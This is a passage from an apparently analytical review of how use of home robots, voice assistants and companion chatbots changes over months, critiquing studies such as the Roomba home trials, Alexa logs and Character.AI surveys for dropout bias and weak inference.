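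- *Rejecters*, who turned against it after trying it, mentioned disenchantment, restrictions and problems in interacting with it.
- *Discontinuers*, who stopped after having taken it up, mentioned how well it adapted to them and how sociable it was.

The resisters' reasons have little to do with novelty. A Dutch university had recruited the participants, but Karotz did not speak Dutch, so they had to use English or German. Someone who finds that tiresome on the first day will probably still find it tiresome in the sixth month. Disenchantment, by contrast, would follow from an expectation gap. The discontinuers complained of a problem like the one Kanda's team tried to solve at the Japanese school by having Robovie learn names and tell secrets.

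According to *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017), which cites the same research, users aged 8 to 77 stopped mainly because they did not enjoy the robot or did not find it useful, regardless of their age. De Graaf and colleagues think a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and relevant to their needs for them to keep using it. A pleasant first session is therefore much better evidence about the early weeks than about the later months.

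All of these participants had volunteered and paid nothing. People who buy a robot might choose more carefully and keep using it longer because they spent money on it, so their dropout rate may differ.

### Thirty vacuum cleaners

In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each household five times over six months. A Roomba has an obvious job, cleaning floors, and holds no conversation, so it is not a social agent, but some owners treated it socially. One woman emailed the researchers the day after delivery to say she had renamed hers from Andreas to Ricky.

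Sung and colleagues gave each household a list of 11 things people do with a Roomba, such as naming it, dressing it up and cleaning with it. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months. Children who had excitedly switched the machine on at two weeks had stopped doing so by two months. One household ticked ten of the 11 activities at two weeks, so it would have ranked among the most enthusiastic in a short test, but at the end it ticked none, not even cleaning.

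Use changed less between two and six months than in the first two months, and the researchers suggest two months as the minimum for studies of robots in homes. One exception was a household that did not use its Roomba regularly until the fifth month, when the family took it to their cottage. An observer who stopped at two months would have classified them as non-users.

De Graaf's interviews also point to two months, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both home studies based their schedules on earlier research. Sung and colleagues timed their fourth visit for two months because Kanda's team had reported settled behaviour at the Japanese school after about that long. De Graaf and colleagues took their timetable from earlier home studies, including later work on the Roomba by Sung's group and a long-term study of Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur. Researchers who visit at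 two weeks, two months and six months can't find that people settle down at five weeks or at three months, so the two-month figure partly reflects the timing of the visits. De Graaf's additional interview at one month does narrow the range for Karotz, since novelty was fading by then and gone by the next interview.

Only one Atlanta household left the study, and it missed just the last visit, so the researchers completed 149 of 150 visits. They kept visiting people who had stopped using the robot, and one household that had ignored its Roomba for four months said it felt comfortable admitting this. This is a strength of the study, because the final impressions came from both enthusiasts and non-users, whereas de Graaf's last interviews came only from people who were still interested.

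Participants in the Roomba study found it harder to remember and describe how they used the robot as it became more ordinary. One said she didn't keep track of using it, just as she didn't keep track of using her refrigerator or microwave. Others felt guilty about how little they used it. When the researchers asked one household why it had run the robot only a couple of times in two months, the family said they should have used it more. People who used the robot less also tended to say that they had used it but could not give details.

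The researchers got round this by showing people a photo of the Roomba and asking when it made sounds. Most regular users knew its start, stop and low-battery signals, while some of the others did not know it made any noise. Similar questions could help in studies of talking robots, since someone who has used one for months should know how it greets them. Guilt has also affected reports about social robots. *Mixed method long term robot usage*, on older adults who hosted robots for between one and 12 months, lists guilt among the feelings that influenced whether people used them.

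Usage logs would have been more accurate, but Sung's group chose not to modify the Roombas. Modifications would have made one owner's suspicion harder to answer. When her Roomba, Ricky, broke down and the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself, she accused them of having given everyone a Roomba "preprogrammed to fail".

### Children with work to do

Video gives a closer view of engagement than visits or interviews, and it showed a clear decline in a study of seven autistic children. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) analysed video of the children playing space-themed maths games on a tablet at home over a month. A small robot called Kiwi gave them feedback and adjusted the difficulty to each child. Trained annotators marked children as engaged when they were paying full attention, responding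 to the robot at once or asking someone in the room for guidance.

The children were engaged 65% of the time on average, with individual averages from 48% to 84%. Engagement fell significantly over the month for every child. One child's average hides a drop from 82% engagement in the first tenth of the recordings to 19% in the last tenth.

The decline came after little use, as the researchers recorded only about three hours per child, well short of the 10-hour barrier. The children may have habituated to Kiwi, or they may have grown tired of maths games, which might have happened just as fast with a tablet alone. The study had no group without the robot, so it can't separate the two explanations.

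The children were engaged about 70% of the time when Kiwi had spoken in the previous minute, and less than half the time when it had been silent for longer. Jain and colleagues take this as support for using well-timed speech to win back a child's attention. But the children's disengagement could also have caused the silence. If the robot mostly spoke in response to what a child did in the game, it would have gone quiet when a child wandered off.

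All seven children improved in reasoning skills and retained what they had learned, even as their engagement fell. A month of maths practice might have produced some of this improvement without a robot. Still, the fall in engagement would have led a researcher to expect a worse result, and the learning results alone would not have shown that some children were losing interest. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) tests more directly whether using a robot brings wider benefits, by having some families of autistic children put their robot away for eight weeks.

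Events in the household can also change how much children use a robot. Cagiltay and colleagues lent a reading robot to 14 families with children aged 10 to 12 for four weeks in the summer. The children read popular-science books aloud, and the robot commented on the text, greeted them by name, recalled books they had read together and told them about itself. Holidays, family visits, other activities, parents' involvement and the children's own interests all affected how they used it. Four weeks is too short for such events to average out, so a drop in use in the third week could be due to either boredom or a holiday.

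The robot also took two or three minutes to wake up, and the child then had to identify herself and choose a book before reading for perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. The wait stays the same over time, but a child will probably tolerate it more readily while she is excited about a new robot. Small inconveniences may therefore reduce use only after the novelty has faded, so a single-session test would tend to underestimate their effect.

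### Older people living alone

*Between Fear and Trust* (2022) followed older people who had an exercise robot called Gymmy at home for six weeks and divided them into "fans" and "skeptics". Most of the skeptics were disappointed when Gymmy did not meet their expectations, saw no novelty in it and did not want to keep it. Yet they thought it could greatly help other people, especially those who were lonely or disabled. A survey on whether such robots are good for older adults would therefore have recorded approval from people who did not want to keep their own.

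The longest study of older users in this section is *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026). It followed five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90, who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot, at home for 18 months. The women rated their loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning greater loneliness.

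| Woman | Before | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months | Wanted to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 | Yes |
| 2 | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 | Yes |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 | Yes |
| 5 | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 | No |
| Mean | 43.2 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 37.4 | |

Four of the five women were less lonely at four months. Nagata and colleagues write that this was not sustained and that the pattern is consistent with a novelty effect. The loneliness scores support this for the first and fourth women, whose scores had nearly returned to their starting levels by 18 months. But the third and fifth kept most of their improvement, and all five scored lower at 18 months than at the start. For the group as a whole, "not sustained" is too pessimistic, because the mean was 7.2 points below its starting level at four months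 and still 5.8 points below it at 18.

Still, the numbers are weak evidence of benefit. There were five women and no comparison group, and a lot can happen to someone in her late eighties in 18 months. The fifth woman, for example, started going to day care more often and had more family visits. The women had also already had the robot for two to five months before the researchers took it away for two months. If some of them missed it, their starting loneliness scores, taken just before it came back, may have been higher than normal, which would make the later improvement look too large. This history also complicates the novelty explanation, because the robot was not new to any of them when the 18 months began.

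Depression scores did not improve consistently either. They rose for two of the women, although both wanted to keep the robot. One had worsening kidney disease, and the other was having trouble with people at her day centre.

The women often showed attachment to RoBoHoN. One made it a cushion. Another kept a cooling agent beside it after it remarked on the heat, and said she could forget bad things while talking to it. When the researchers replaced her robot with an apparently identical one, she was confused because its count of days since first activation had restarted. Despite her attachment, her loneliness score fell only slightly, from 47 to 45.

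The fifth woman's loneliness, by contrast, fell by eight points, and her son noticed that she talked more at home. But she declined to keep the robot because its conversation was repetitive. Among these five women, wanting the robot was a poor guide to who seemed to benefit from it.

All five women rated the robot fairly easy to use throughout, although slow, repetitive or off-topic replies were the most common complaint. Nagata and colleagues suggest that the usability scores mostly reflected how easily the women could operate the robot, and that brief exchanges about the date or weather kept them using it. The robot's logs were unavailable after the first eight months, so evidence of use in the remaining ten months comes from the women, their families and the researchers' contact with them.

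The more familiar pattern is a benefit that disappears within months. Nagata and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues of Hyodol, a conversational robot doll. Users had significantly fewer depressive symptoms at three months, but the reduction was no longer evident at six. Nagata and colleagues connect this with novelty decay, which is reasonable, since people who enjoy the doll less may also get less comfort from it. But a result can stop being statistically significant because the effect has shrunk or disappeared, or because fewer people remain to be measured. Whichever happened here, a three-month study would have reported the benefit without being able to show whether it would last.

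### A robot the children outgrew

Families can stay attached to a robot after they no longer need it for its original purpose. In 2021, 20 families with children aged three to six hosted a reading robot for several months as part of a literacy programme. The children were strongly engaged and made gains in learning. Four years later, when the children were seven to ten and had outgrown the robot's lessons, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of the families again for *The robot that stayed* and found that 18 still had the robot.

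Some families still charged the robot and switched it on, or used it to play music. Others kept it as a memento of the child's early years, described it as a member of the household, or treated it as retired. It was now almost no use for its original purpose, teaching a small child to read, partly because the children had learned to read. Use of a tutor can decline because the tutor succeeded, but a usage curve would show this as failure.

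Keeping a robot is weak evidence of attachment by itself. Zhao and McEwen point out that families may keep an expensive device because throwing it away seems wasteful or because a younger child might want it. The interviews are stronger evidence, since parents and children described feeling affection for the robot and taking care of it. But they were looking back over four years, and nostalgia may have improved their memories.

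Zhao and McEwen counted the robots that families still had, while de Graaf's team lost two thirds of its Karotz interviewees in six months as people stopped using theirs. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, though the survival rate in Zhao and McEwen's study looks far better. De Graaf's interviewees were allowed to keep their rabbits, and quite a few might still have had them, unused, four years later.

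## Logs and diaries of voice assistant use

A smart speaker (a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant such as Alexa or Google Assistant) leaves a much better record of its use than a robot rabbit does. Amazon and Google keep a list of the commands each device picks up, and owners can look through it. Researchers with access to that list can count what a household asked for each day without visiting or relying on anyone's memory.

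### What a log records

Purao, Hao and Meng (2021) collected logs from seven people over 65 in the Boston area for *The Use of Smart Home Speakers by the Elderly*. A typical line gives a date, a time and a few words, such as "Set a timer for 6 minutes" at 5:34 on a Thursday afternoon. The line does not show who in the house wanted the timer or whether it was useful to them.

In 2,011 of the 6,833 log entries, the only word was "Alexa". This happens when someone says the name, pauses and then gives the command, so one request produces two entries. A user who learns to give the command without pausing will therefore appear to use the device less, and a decline in raw counts could be mistaken for novelty decay.

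Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, kept only 1,049 of the 4,150 commands that their seven participants gave in three weeks. They excluded 1,329 spoken inside a chat, a game or another add-on app, 998 that consisted only of "Alexa", 437 that Amazon had flagged as unknown or unavailable, 174 that made no sense ("do wine half a tesla minute") and 163 that told the device to stop. Excluding these commands is a sensible way to find out what people wanted, but two teams with the same log could report levels of use that differ by a factor of four if only one of them did this.

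Of the 1,049 commands, 15% repeated or slightly reworded the one before. The log lacked precise timestamps and Alexa's answers, so the researchers could not tell whether someone was correcting a mistake or just wanted to know the time again. *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a study that put audio recorders in the homes of 15 older adults because logs and later interviews miss much of how people react to errors. A log also omits requests that people have stopped making because they expect them to fail, and those would be the best evidence of expectation drift.

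### People who already owned a speaker

A much larger set of logs came from Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and colleagues at Mozilla and Yahoo. According to Mozilla, 170 owners shared their logs after removing personal information. A study of Google Home by Bentley and colleagues reports the same number of homes, average time span and number of commands as the Google Home half of Ammari's data, so the two studies evidently use the same logs and aren't independent evidence.

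| | Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 82 | 88 |
| Commands | 193,665 | 65,499 |
| Average span of a log | 210 days | 110 days |
| Commands per day of use | 18.2 | 23.2 |
| Commands per calendar day | 11.2 | 6.8 |

The last row divides the commands by the number of devices and days. Google Home received more commands than Alexa on days when people used their speakers, but fewer over all days. If the figures for days of use pool all such days, Alexa owners used their speakers on about 62% of days and Google Home owners on about 29%. Counting only days of use hides a common kind of decline, in which people turn to the speaker less often but use it as much as ever when they do. Robovie's visitors in the school corridor behaved like this. A few heavy users also pull the averages up. Purao and colleagues give a median of 4.1 commands a day for Bentley's households, well below the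 mean of 6.8.

People asked for much the same things on both systems, and the three largest categories were music, searches and control of other devices, mostly lights. Bentley's team found that households explored few new topics over the months, although some commands grew longer as people tried other wordings. Garg and Sengupta (2020), describing Bentley's results in *He Is Just Like Me*, write that use settled after the first few days. Sciuto and colleagues, whose participants had owned a speaker for about a year on average, also saw use level off after some early experimenting. Purao and colleagues report that use then stayed constant from week to week.

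Total use among these owners therefore did not keep falling for months. After the first days they already used only a few functions, which left little room for the later narrowing that is often described. They tried things out, kept using what was useful and mostly ignored the rest. A survey of owners by Voicebot (2020), a trade publication on voice technology, is consistent with this. Owners still mainly used their assistants for music, questions, weather, timers and alarms, and the share using add-on voice apps was not growing.

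These participants were unusually keen. Bentley's households had bought a Google Home within a year of its launch. Sciuto's participants came from an online forum, and their median age was 32 and 72% were men. People who stopped using their speaker after two weeks would have had little reason to volunteer their logs. The logs therefore show steady use among people who kept using their speakers, but they are little help in estimating how many people did.

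### Older adults given a new speaker

Pradhan's and Purao's teams installed speakers for people who had never had one, so their logs start on the first day of use. Pradhan's participants used a computer, smartphone or tablet less than once a day. They gave the speaker an average of 60 commands in the first week, 50 in the second and 40 in the third.

| Type of command | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
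|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 146 | 119 | 101 |
| Music | 100 | 31 | 8 |
| Chatting to Alexa | 48 | 55 | 40 |
| Weather | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| Grocery list | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Add-on apps | 1 | 71 | 38 |
| All commands, including other types | 418 | 351 | 280 |

(The paper prints 109 for information in week 3, but its own percentages and total imply 101.)

The number of commands fell by 138 between the first week and the third, and music accounted for 92 of that drop, even though the researchers had paid for a subscription. One man said he used the device early on partly because he was curious about what it could do. Requests for information stayed at about 35% of commands every week, which fits Pradhan and colleagues' description of this use of Alexa as consistent, but the number of these requests fell by 31%, almost as much as the total.

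The researchers introduced the add-on apps at the end of the first week, which raised the second week's total. Excluding music and the apps, the weekly totals were 317, 249 and 234, so the decline had nearly levelled off by the third week. This resembles a habituation curve, but many other curves would also fit three points.

An automated phone system also called participants every evening to ask what they had done with the speaker. The team used a machine so that people would feel less obliged to please a researcher. Participants answered 16 of 18 calls on average. In the interviews, all seven said they wanted to keep using the speaker, including those whose use had dropped. One woman whose use had dropped said she had been "more excited because it was new" but was now more willing to use it because it was familiar. Her log alone would look like fading interest, but her interview suggests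 that comfort was replacing excitement, much as the mere-exposure effect predicts.

Participants' early opinions of a function were sometimes a poor guide to how much they would use it. They liked the idea of help with memory when they first saw the device, but reminders made up only 2.5% of their commands and timers 0.4%. Some were doubtful about reminders because they depended on electricity, an internet connection and the user remembering to set them. Participants might well have ranked reminders near the top in a questionnaire given straight after the demonstration.

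Purao's seven participants had their speakers for between 178 and 413 days. For six of them, use peaked in the first few months and then declined, while the seventh person's use rose slightly over time. The researchers say they can't tell from the counts whether the early peaks came from curiosity or from learning to use the device. The decline was also less uniform than the trend line suggests. Three people started enthusiastically and then dropped off, while the others had slow starts, gaps or fairly even use. One of these others stopped for 92 days near the end and then resumed, so a study that ended during the gap would have recorded that person as having quit.

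A single day can also distort curves based on so few people. One participant gave 196 commands in a day, more than their monthly average of about 112. A day like that could create an early peak or hide a decline, depending on when it fell.

Long-term users describe their speakers more warmly in interviews. In *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, Chang, Sheng and Gu (2024) spoke to 20 people aged 60 or over in Shanghai who had used a speaker for at least six months. Nearly all played music on it, and many had made it part of a routine, such as taking medicine. A 73-year-old man compared his to a well-behaved granddaughter and sometimes asked it questions he already knew the answers to, because he enjoyed hearing how it would reply. Participants who felt attached to their speakers put up with occasional errors. Because the study excluded newer users, it can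 explain why some people keep using a speaker but not how common such people are.

### Parents and children

Garg and Sengupta combined interviews with the Google Home logs of 18 families and found that a household's total use can stay level while its members change how they use the assistant. The logs contained 38,465 commands, listed under each person's own profile, and covered 58 weeks on average.

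Adults mostly settled on playing music and controlling other devices. They kept trying new types of command but rarely adopted them. Device control did grow in some homes, as families bought lights, cameras and thermostats that the speaker could operate. One father, who had bought his speaker for music, later said his house was "functioning because I have Google Home placed everywhere". In the notation used earlier, B rose for him because the house around the speaker had changed.

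Children's experiments more often turned into regular habits. In one family, a 13-year-old boy mainly played games with the speaker for the first year, then moved on to alarms, weather and music. His six-year-old sister at first played games and had emotional conversations with it, but after a year she used it more for music and controlling other devices. In another family, a four-year-old girl asked the speaker whether it loved her, and she repeated the conversation at least every other week for six months. Her mother said she eventually grew out of it. These changes look like expectation drift, but they may also reflect how much small children change in a year.

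Families also stopped using their speakers for long periods. On average, a household gave no commands in 15 of the weeks covered, about a quarter of the total. Some of this was due to holidays and visitors, and some to loss of interest. The family of the 13-year-old kept theirs unplugged from week 5 to week 30 because they worried that it was always listening and doubted that it was useful. By the time of the interview, the mother said, "now we are hooked to it". Garg and Sengupta's average of 37 commands a week includes only weeks in which a family used the speaker, so those 25 weeks don't lower it.

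### Steady use of something people stop noticing

Diaries can give a different impression from logs. Cho and colleagues followed eight households for 12 weeks with diaries and found that the speaker lost its presence at home, whereas the logs of Bentley's and Sciuto's households showed steady use. Both findings can be true, because people can keep using a speaker for routine tasks while noticing it less. A family that sets a timer every evening produces a steady log but may have nothing to write in a diary. De Graaf's interviewees said something similar about Karotz once it had become normal.

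Voice and physical form help explain why a speaker has so much presence at first. People tend to expect a conversation from a device that talks and has a name and a personality. One of Pradhan's participants worried beforehand that a voice in his house would startle him, and another "felt dumb talking to this machine". Garg and Sengupta cite research in which children judged a device's intelligence partly by whether it spoke and whether it had a face or was a plain cylinder. They also cite Luger and Sellen, who found a wide expectation gap among users of voice assistants on phones. Frustrated users cut their requests down to a minimum or gradually gave up.

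After that, a speaker's form does little to renew interest. Unlike QRIO, it cannot approach anyone or dance, and it mostly responds only when someone calls it. Some of Chang's participants gave their speaker a purpose by choosing where to put it. One woman kept hers in the kitchen next to her medicine box, because she fetched water for her pills there. This linked the speaker to a daily task and so gave her a reason to notice it.

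The logs and diaries are hard to compare for several other reasons. Bentley's and Sciuto's participants had chosen to own a speaker, and many were enthusiasts, while Purao's received one through a study. Logs count commands, while diaries record what people find worth mentioning. The diary study also covered only eight households. Even if all eight had lost interest, the true share among households in general could be as low as 69% at the usual 95% level of confidence, and that holds only if the eight were picked at random. Diaries are good for finding out *how* people stop paying attention to a speaker, but a study of this size can't show how often that happens.

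### How many new owners stop

Amazon has the records needed to answer that question, but outsiders have seen only parts of them. Anand (2021), in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*, reported on internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021. By the company's figures, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by the second week in at least some years. Trusted Reviews' *Alexa, have you peaked?* reports, from the same documents, that only 56% of people with an Echo Dot, Amazon's cheapest smart speaker, used it weekly.

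Amazon disputed many of the numbers as outdated or wrong. It told Voicebot, in *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest as Smart Speaker Sales Slow* (2021), that the "vast majority" of customers who register a device are active a month later and beyond, but it gave no percentage. Both statements could be true, because a company might well call 80% a vast majority, and some people who are inactive in their second week come back later.

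If the figures are roughly right, the biggest loss of users may come before most academic studies of existing owners begin. The figures don't show that novelty decay caused this loss. Many of the devices were Christmas presents, and someone who never wanted a speaker may not have felt a novelty effect at all.

Another Amazon memo, dated 2019, said that within three hours, new users had found half the features they would ever use. Amazon replied that the figure came from 2016 and was no longer accurate. The figure is consistent with Bentley's and Sciuto's logs, in which use settled early. But a person who discovers timers and the radio on the first evening may use both for years, even without exploring further.

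### Assistants rebuilt on language models

The old Alexa mostly handled single commands, so people could reach its limits quickly. Fortune (2025) published a trial of its successor, Alexa+, by a reviewer whose family had eventually lost interest in the original and grown impatient with it. Alexa+ uses generative AI and can hold longer conversations that draw on earlier ones. If people went back to music and timers because the old Alexa's conversation was limited, they should use Alexa+ for a wider range of things and continue to do so.

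Amazon's figures do show more use. Tom's Guide, in *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI*, reported early in 2026 that customers used Alexa+ two to three times as often as the older version, notably to control devices at home. Amazon (2026) gave the same multiple in October, when it counted hundreds of millions of customers. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly double the volume of conversation on Amazon's televisions and streaming devices. Customers also completed three times as many purchases by Amazon's count, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

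These company figures measure the amount of use, not retention. People will also say more to an assistant that can discuss a recipe than to one that only sets the oven timer, even if they use each on the same number of days. Novelty effects tend to surge after a system changes, so one would expect a doubling soon after an upgrade whether or not it lasts.

Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told CNBC that "Every week in a customer's journey, engagement goes up", according to *Amazon wants Alexa+ to be the reason you keep Prime*. Novelty decay alone would lower engagement. But Rausch did not say how Amazon measures engagement, how many weeks he meant or whether the average includes customers who have stopped using Alexa. If the average excludes them, dropout alone could raise it, as it could have for Karotz.

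Amazon could check this without a new experiment. It released Alexa+ to customers in stages, so it can compare new and long-standing users in the same week. The same comparison could be made between school classes that meet a robot in different months. Amazon would have to include people who have stopped using Alexa+.

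## Surveys and interviews with companion app users

Companion apps are chatbots built for friendship, romance or emotional support. They offer little besides conversation, so novelty decay might hurt them more than it hurts Alexa, which people can still ask for the weather after they tire of chatting to it. Early studies disagreed about this, and they also recruited people differently. People who were assigned a chatbot soon lost enthusiasm for it, while people who had chosen one often grew closer to it.

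### Assigned and chosen chatbots

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University asked 118 people, mostly students, to talk seven times over three weeks to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for chatbots four times. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. Their ratings of things that normally help people get acquainted, such as intimacy, empathy and self-disclosure, fell from one conversation to the next, and they felt little friendship for Mitsuku. Croes and Antheunis saw a novelty effect in the first conversation, after which the chatbot became predictable and less enjoyable.

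In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), the two researchers described the disappointment in more detail. Participants first found Mitsuku funny and were impressed by how much it knew. Then they noticed that it repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate replies. Habituation could explain part of the decline. But participants couldn't notice the forgetfulness until their second conversation, so part of the decline was probably an expectation gap that opened once there were earlier chats to remember.

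Over 12 weeks, Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently chosen to start using Replika, a popular companion app. Relationships mostly formed gradually, and people grew closer to Replika as they told it more about themselves, although the pace varied a lot and technical problems ended some relationships. The team had earlier interviewed 18 established users, who typically started out of curiosity and came to trust the chatbot. Some then talked to it less often but still valued it, much as some smart speaker owners grew more comfortable with their device while using it less. But all 18 already considered Replika a friend, so their accounts can't show how often curiosity leads to friendship.

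*A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), a doctoral thesis, combines these two studies with a third, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023). In the third study, 28 new users, some of whom were also in the group of 25, answered questions every two weeks for 12 weeks. The range of topics they discussed with Replika could shrink as the relationship matured, but users could find even talk about their daily activities personal or intimate. The narrower range may therefore not have meant fading interest, even though it would look that way in a chat log.

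| | Mitsuku | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| People | 118 | 25 |
| Why they used it | Researchers assigned it | They had already started |
| Duration | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Evidence | Ratings after each chat | Repeated interviews |
| Usual course | Decline | Growing closeness, with wide variation |

These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to recruitment alone. Replika and Mitsuku are different products, and interviews pick up individual histories that are lost in an average rating. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a set of case studies of people using a chatbot based on GPT-4, notes the same conflict between laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in daily life, and argues that conventional analysis is poorly suited to something as changeable as friendship. Recruitment surely matters too, since anyone who disliked Replika within an hour was unlikely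 to sign up for 12 weeks of interviews about it, while the Tilburg students had agreed to keep talking to Mitsuku whether they liked it or not.

People who need company may also respond well to an assigned chatbot. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports on severely lonely college students in China who used Replika. At one, three and five months, their loneliness had fallen more than that of students who received standard psychological support. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on social health in 183 people after 21 days. The Chinese result doesn't contradict the Tilburg one, because loneliness is a different measure from closeness to a chatbot, but it suggests that students without a particular need for company are a poor guide to how lonely people will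 respond.

### A new chatbot for experienced users

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two designs by assigning a new chatbot to people who already had a companion. They first surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI, an app where people talk to a wide variety of characters, many created by other users. They then invited 139 of them to chat once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot". Study Bot was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to be a companion who listens, and it had no name, face or personality of its own. From the second week, it had the text of the participant's earlier chats.

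Participants rated Study Bot each week on 22 measures. The table shows average ratings on five of them, on a scale from 1 to 7, beside the ratings that users gave their own companions in the first survey. "Relationship intensity" includes feeling that the companion is irreplaceable, and "tolerance" is an urge to use it more and more.

| Measure | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
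|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 5.78 | 5.55 | 4.75 | 5.07 | 5.30 |
| Engagement | 4.43 | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.97 | 4.24 |
| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Relationship intensity | 3.98 | 3.23 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| Tolerance | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.47 |

Ratings dropped in the second week and then recovered at least partly. A two-week study would have found much the same decline as Croes and Antheunis did. Hwang and colleagues think that participants carried over their view of their own companion to Study Bot, since people who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. This would explain the high ratings in the first week. By the second week, participants had presumably noticed how plain Study Bot was, and an expectation gap opened. The gap may have narrowed again because they came to expect less, or because Study Bot had more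 of their past conversations to draw on. The ratings don't show which explanation is right.

Dropout offers a third explanation. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 95 in the second and 84 in the fourth, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that less engaged people were more likely to leave, which may exaggerate attachment. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone in the fourth week had also taken part in the second, and that the 11 people who left in between had rated their attachment at 2.5 in the second week. The other 84 would then have averaged

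(95 × 4.17 − 11 × 2.5) / 84 ≈ 4.39

in that week, so dropout would account for 0.22 of the 0.48-point rise, a little under half. To explain nearly all of it, every one of the 11 would have had to give the lowest possible rating. Some of the recovery was therefore probably real.

Hwang and colleagues also estimate that ratings on most of the measures would match those of people's own companions after a few more sessions. This estimate is much less certain because they fitted a parabola to a handful of time points. A parabola that has turned upwards keeps rising forever, but real ratings might just as easily level off.

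### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks is still short for a relationship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then 439 of them again about 12 months later. Everyone had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, and about half for more than a year, so most of the novelty had probably worn off by then.

Of the 439 who answered again, 108 had stopped using the app and 331 (75%) were still using it. This is the best available figure for retention on a companion app, but it is a poor estimate of how many new users stay. It leaves out everyone who quit in the first month, when the loss may be greatest, as Amazon's figures for Alexa suggest. It also leaves out the 743 people who did not return to the survey. The share of the original group still using the app could be anywhere from 28%, if all of them had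 quit, to 91%, if none had.

Most of the missing people probably didn't leave the study because they disliked Character.AI. The researchers couldn't contact roughly 700 of the 743, about 60% of the original group, because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website that recruited them for paid surveys. Heavy users were less likely to answer the second survey but more likely to keep using the app, which suggests that 75% may be somewhat too low for this group of established users.

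In a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month, according to Zhang and colleagues. At least two thirds of those who had tried one were therefore regular users when surveyed, though some may have started only recently.

The 331 who stayed were asked in both surveys to describe their relationship with the app's chatbots in a few keywords. In the first survey, 173 (52%) gave answers that suggested companionship, and in the second, 217 (66%) did. This is expectation drift from using a tool towards having a relationship. The shift was smaller in the finer categories, where "supportive companion" rose from 40.2% to 42.3% and "tool, assistant, and system" fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. A language model sorted the answers and the researchers checked only 30 of them,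 so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that engagement persisted. They measured "interaction intensity" with seven questions about time spent, daily routine and feelings about the chatbots. Intensity in the first survey predicted intensity a year later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. But this only means that people who were more engaged than others tended to remain so, and the coefficient would be the same if everyone's use had halved.

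Average engagement fell. Time spent per day dropped from 2.69 to 2.24 on a six-point scale, where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60. Agreement with "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell from 4.03 to 2.84 out of 7, the largest drop on any of the seven questions. Willingness to disclose personal things barely changed. Some of the decline occurred because the first averages include heavy users who didn't answer again. Still, the pattern resembles that of Replika's established users, who talked to it less without becoming more distant.

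### Lower well-being

The study's main finding is that people who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They adjusted for well-being and engagement a year earlier, and for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots. After these adjustments, a person one standard deviation above average in interaction intensity scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on well-being. This difference is small; the coefficient for well-being a year earlier was 0.75.

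The researchers propose that chatbots displace human company. People with higher intensity spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with others felt better (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human company:

−0.08 ≈ −0.06 + (−0.17 × 0.14)

where −0.06 is what remains. The abstract says that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links, but by this arithmetic it accounts for less than a third of the one for intensity. The claim seems to rest on the remainder no longer being statistically significant (p = 0.074), which is weak evidence that it is zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remainder was larger (−0.11) and was significant.

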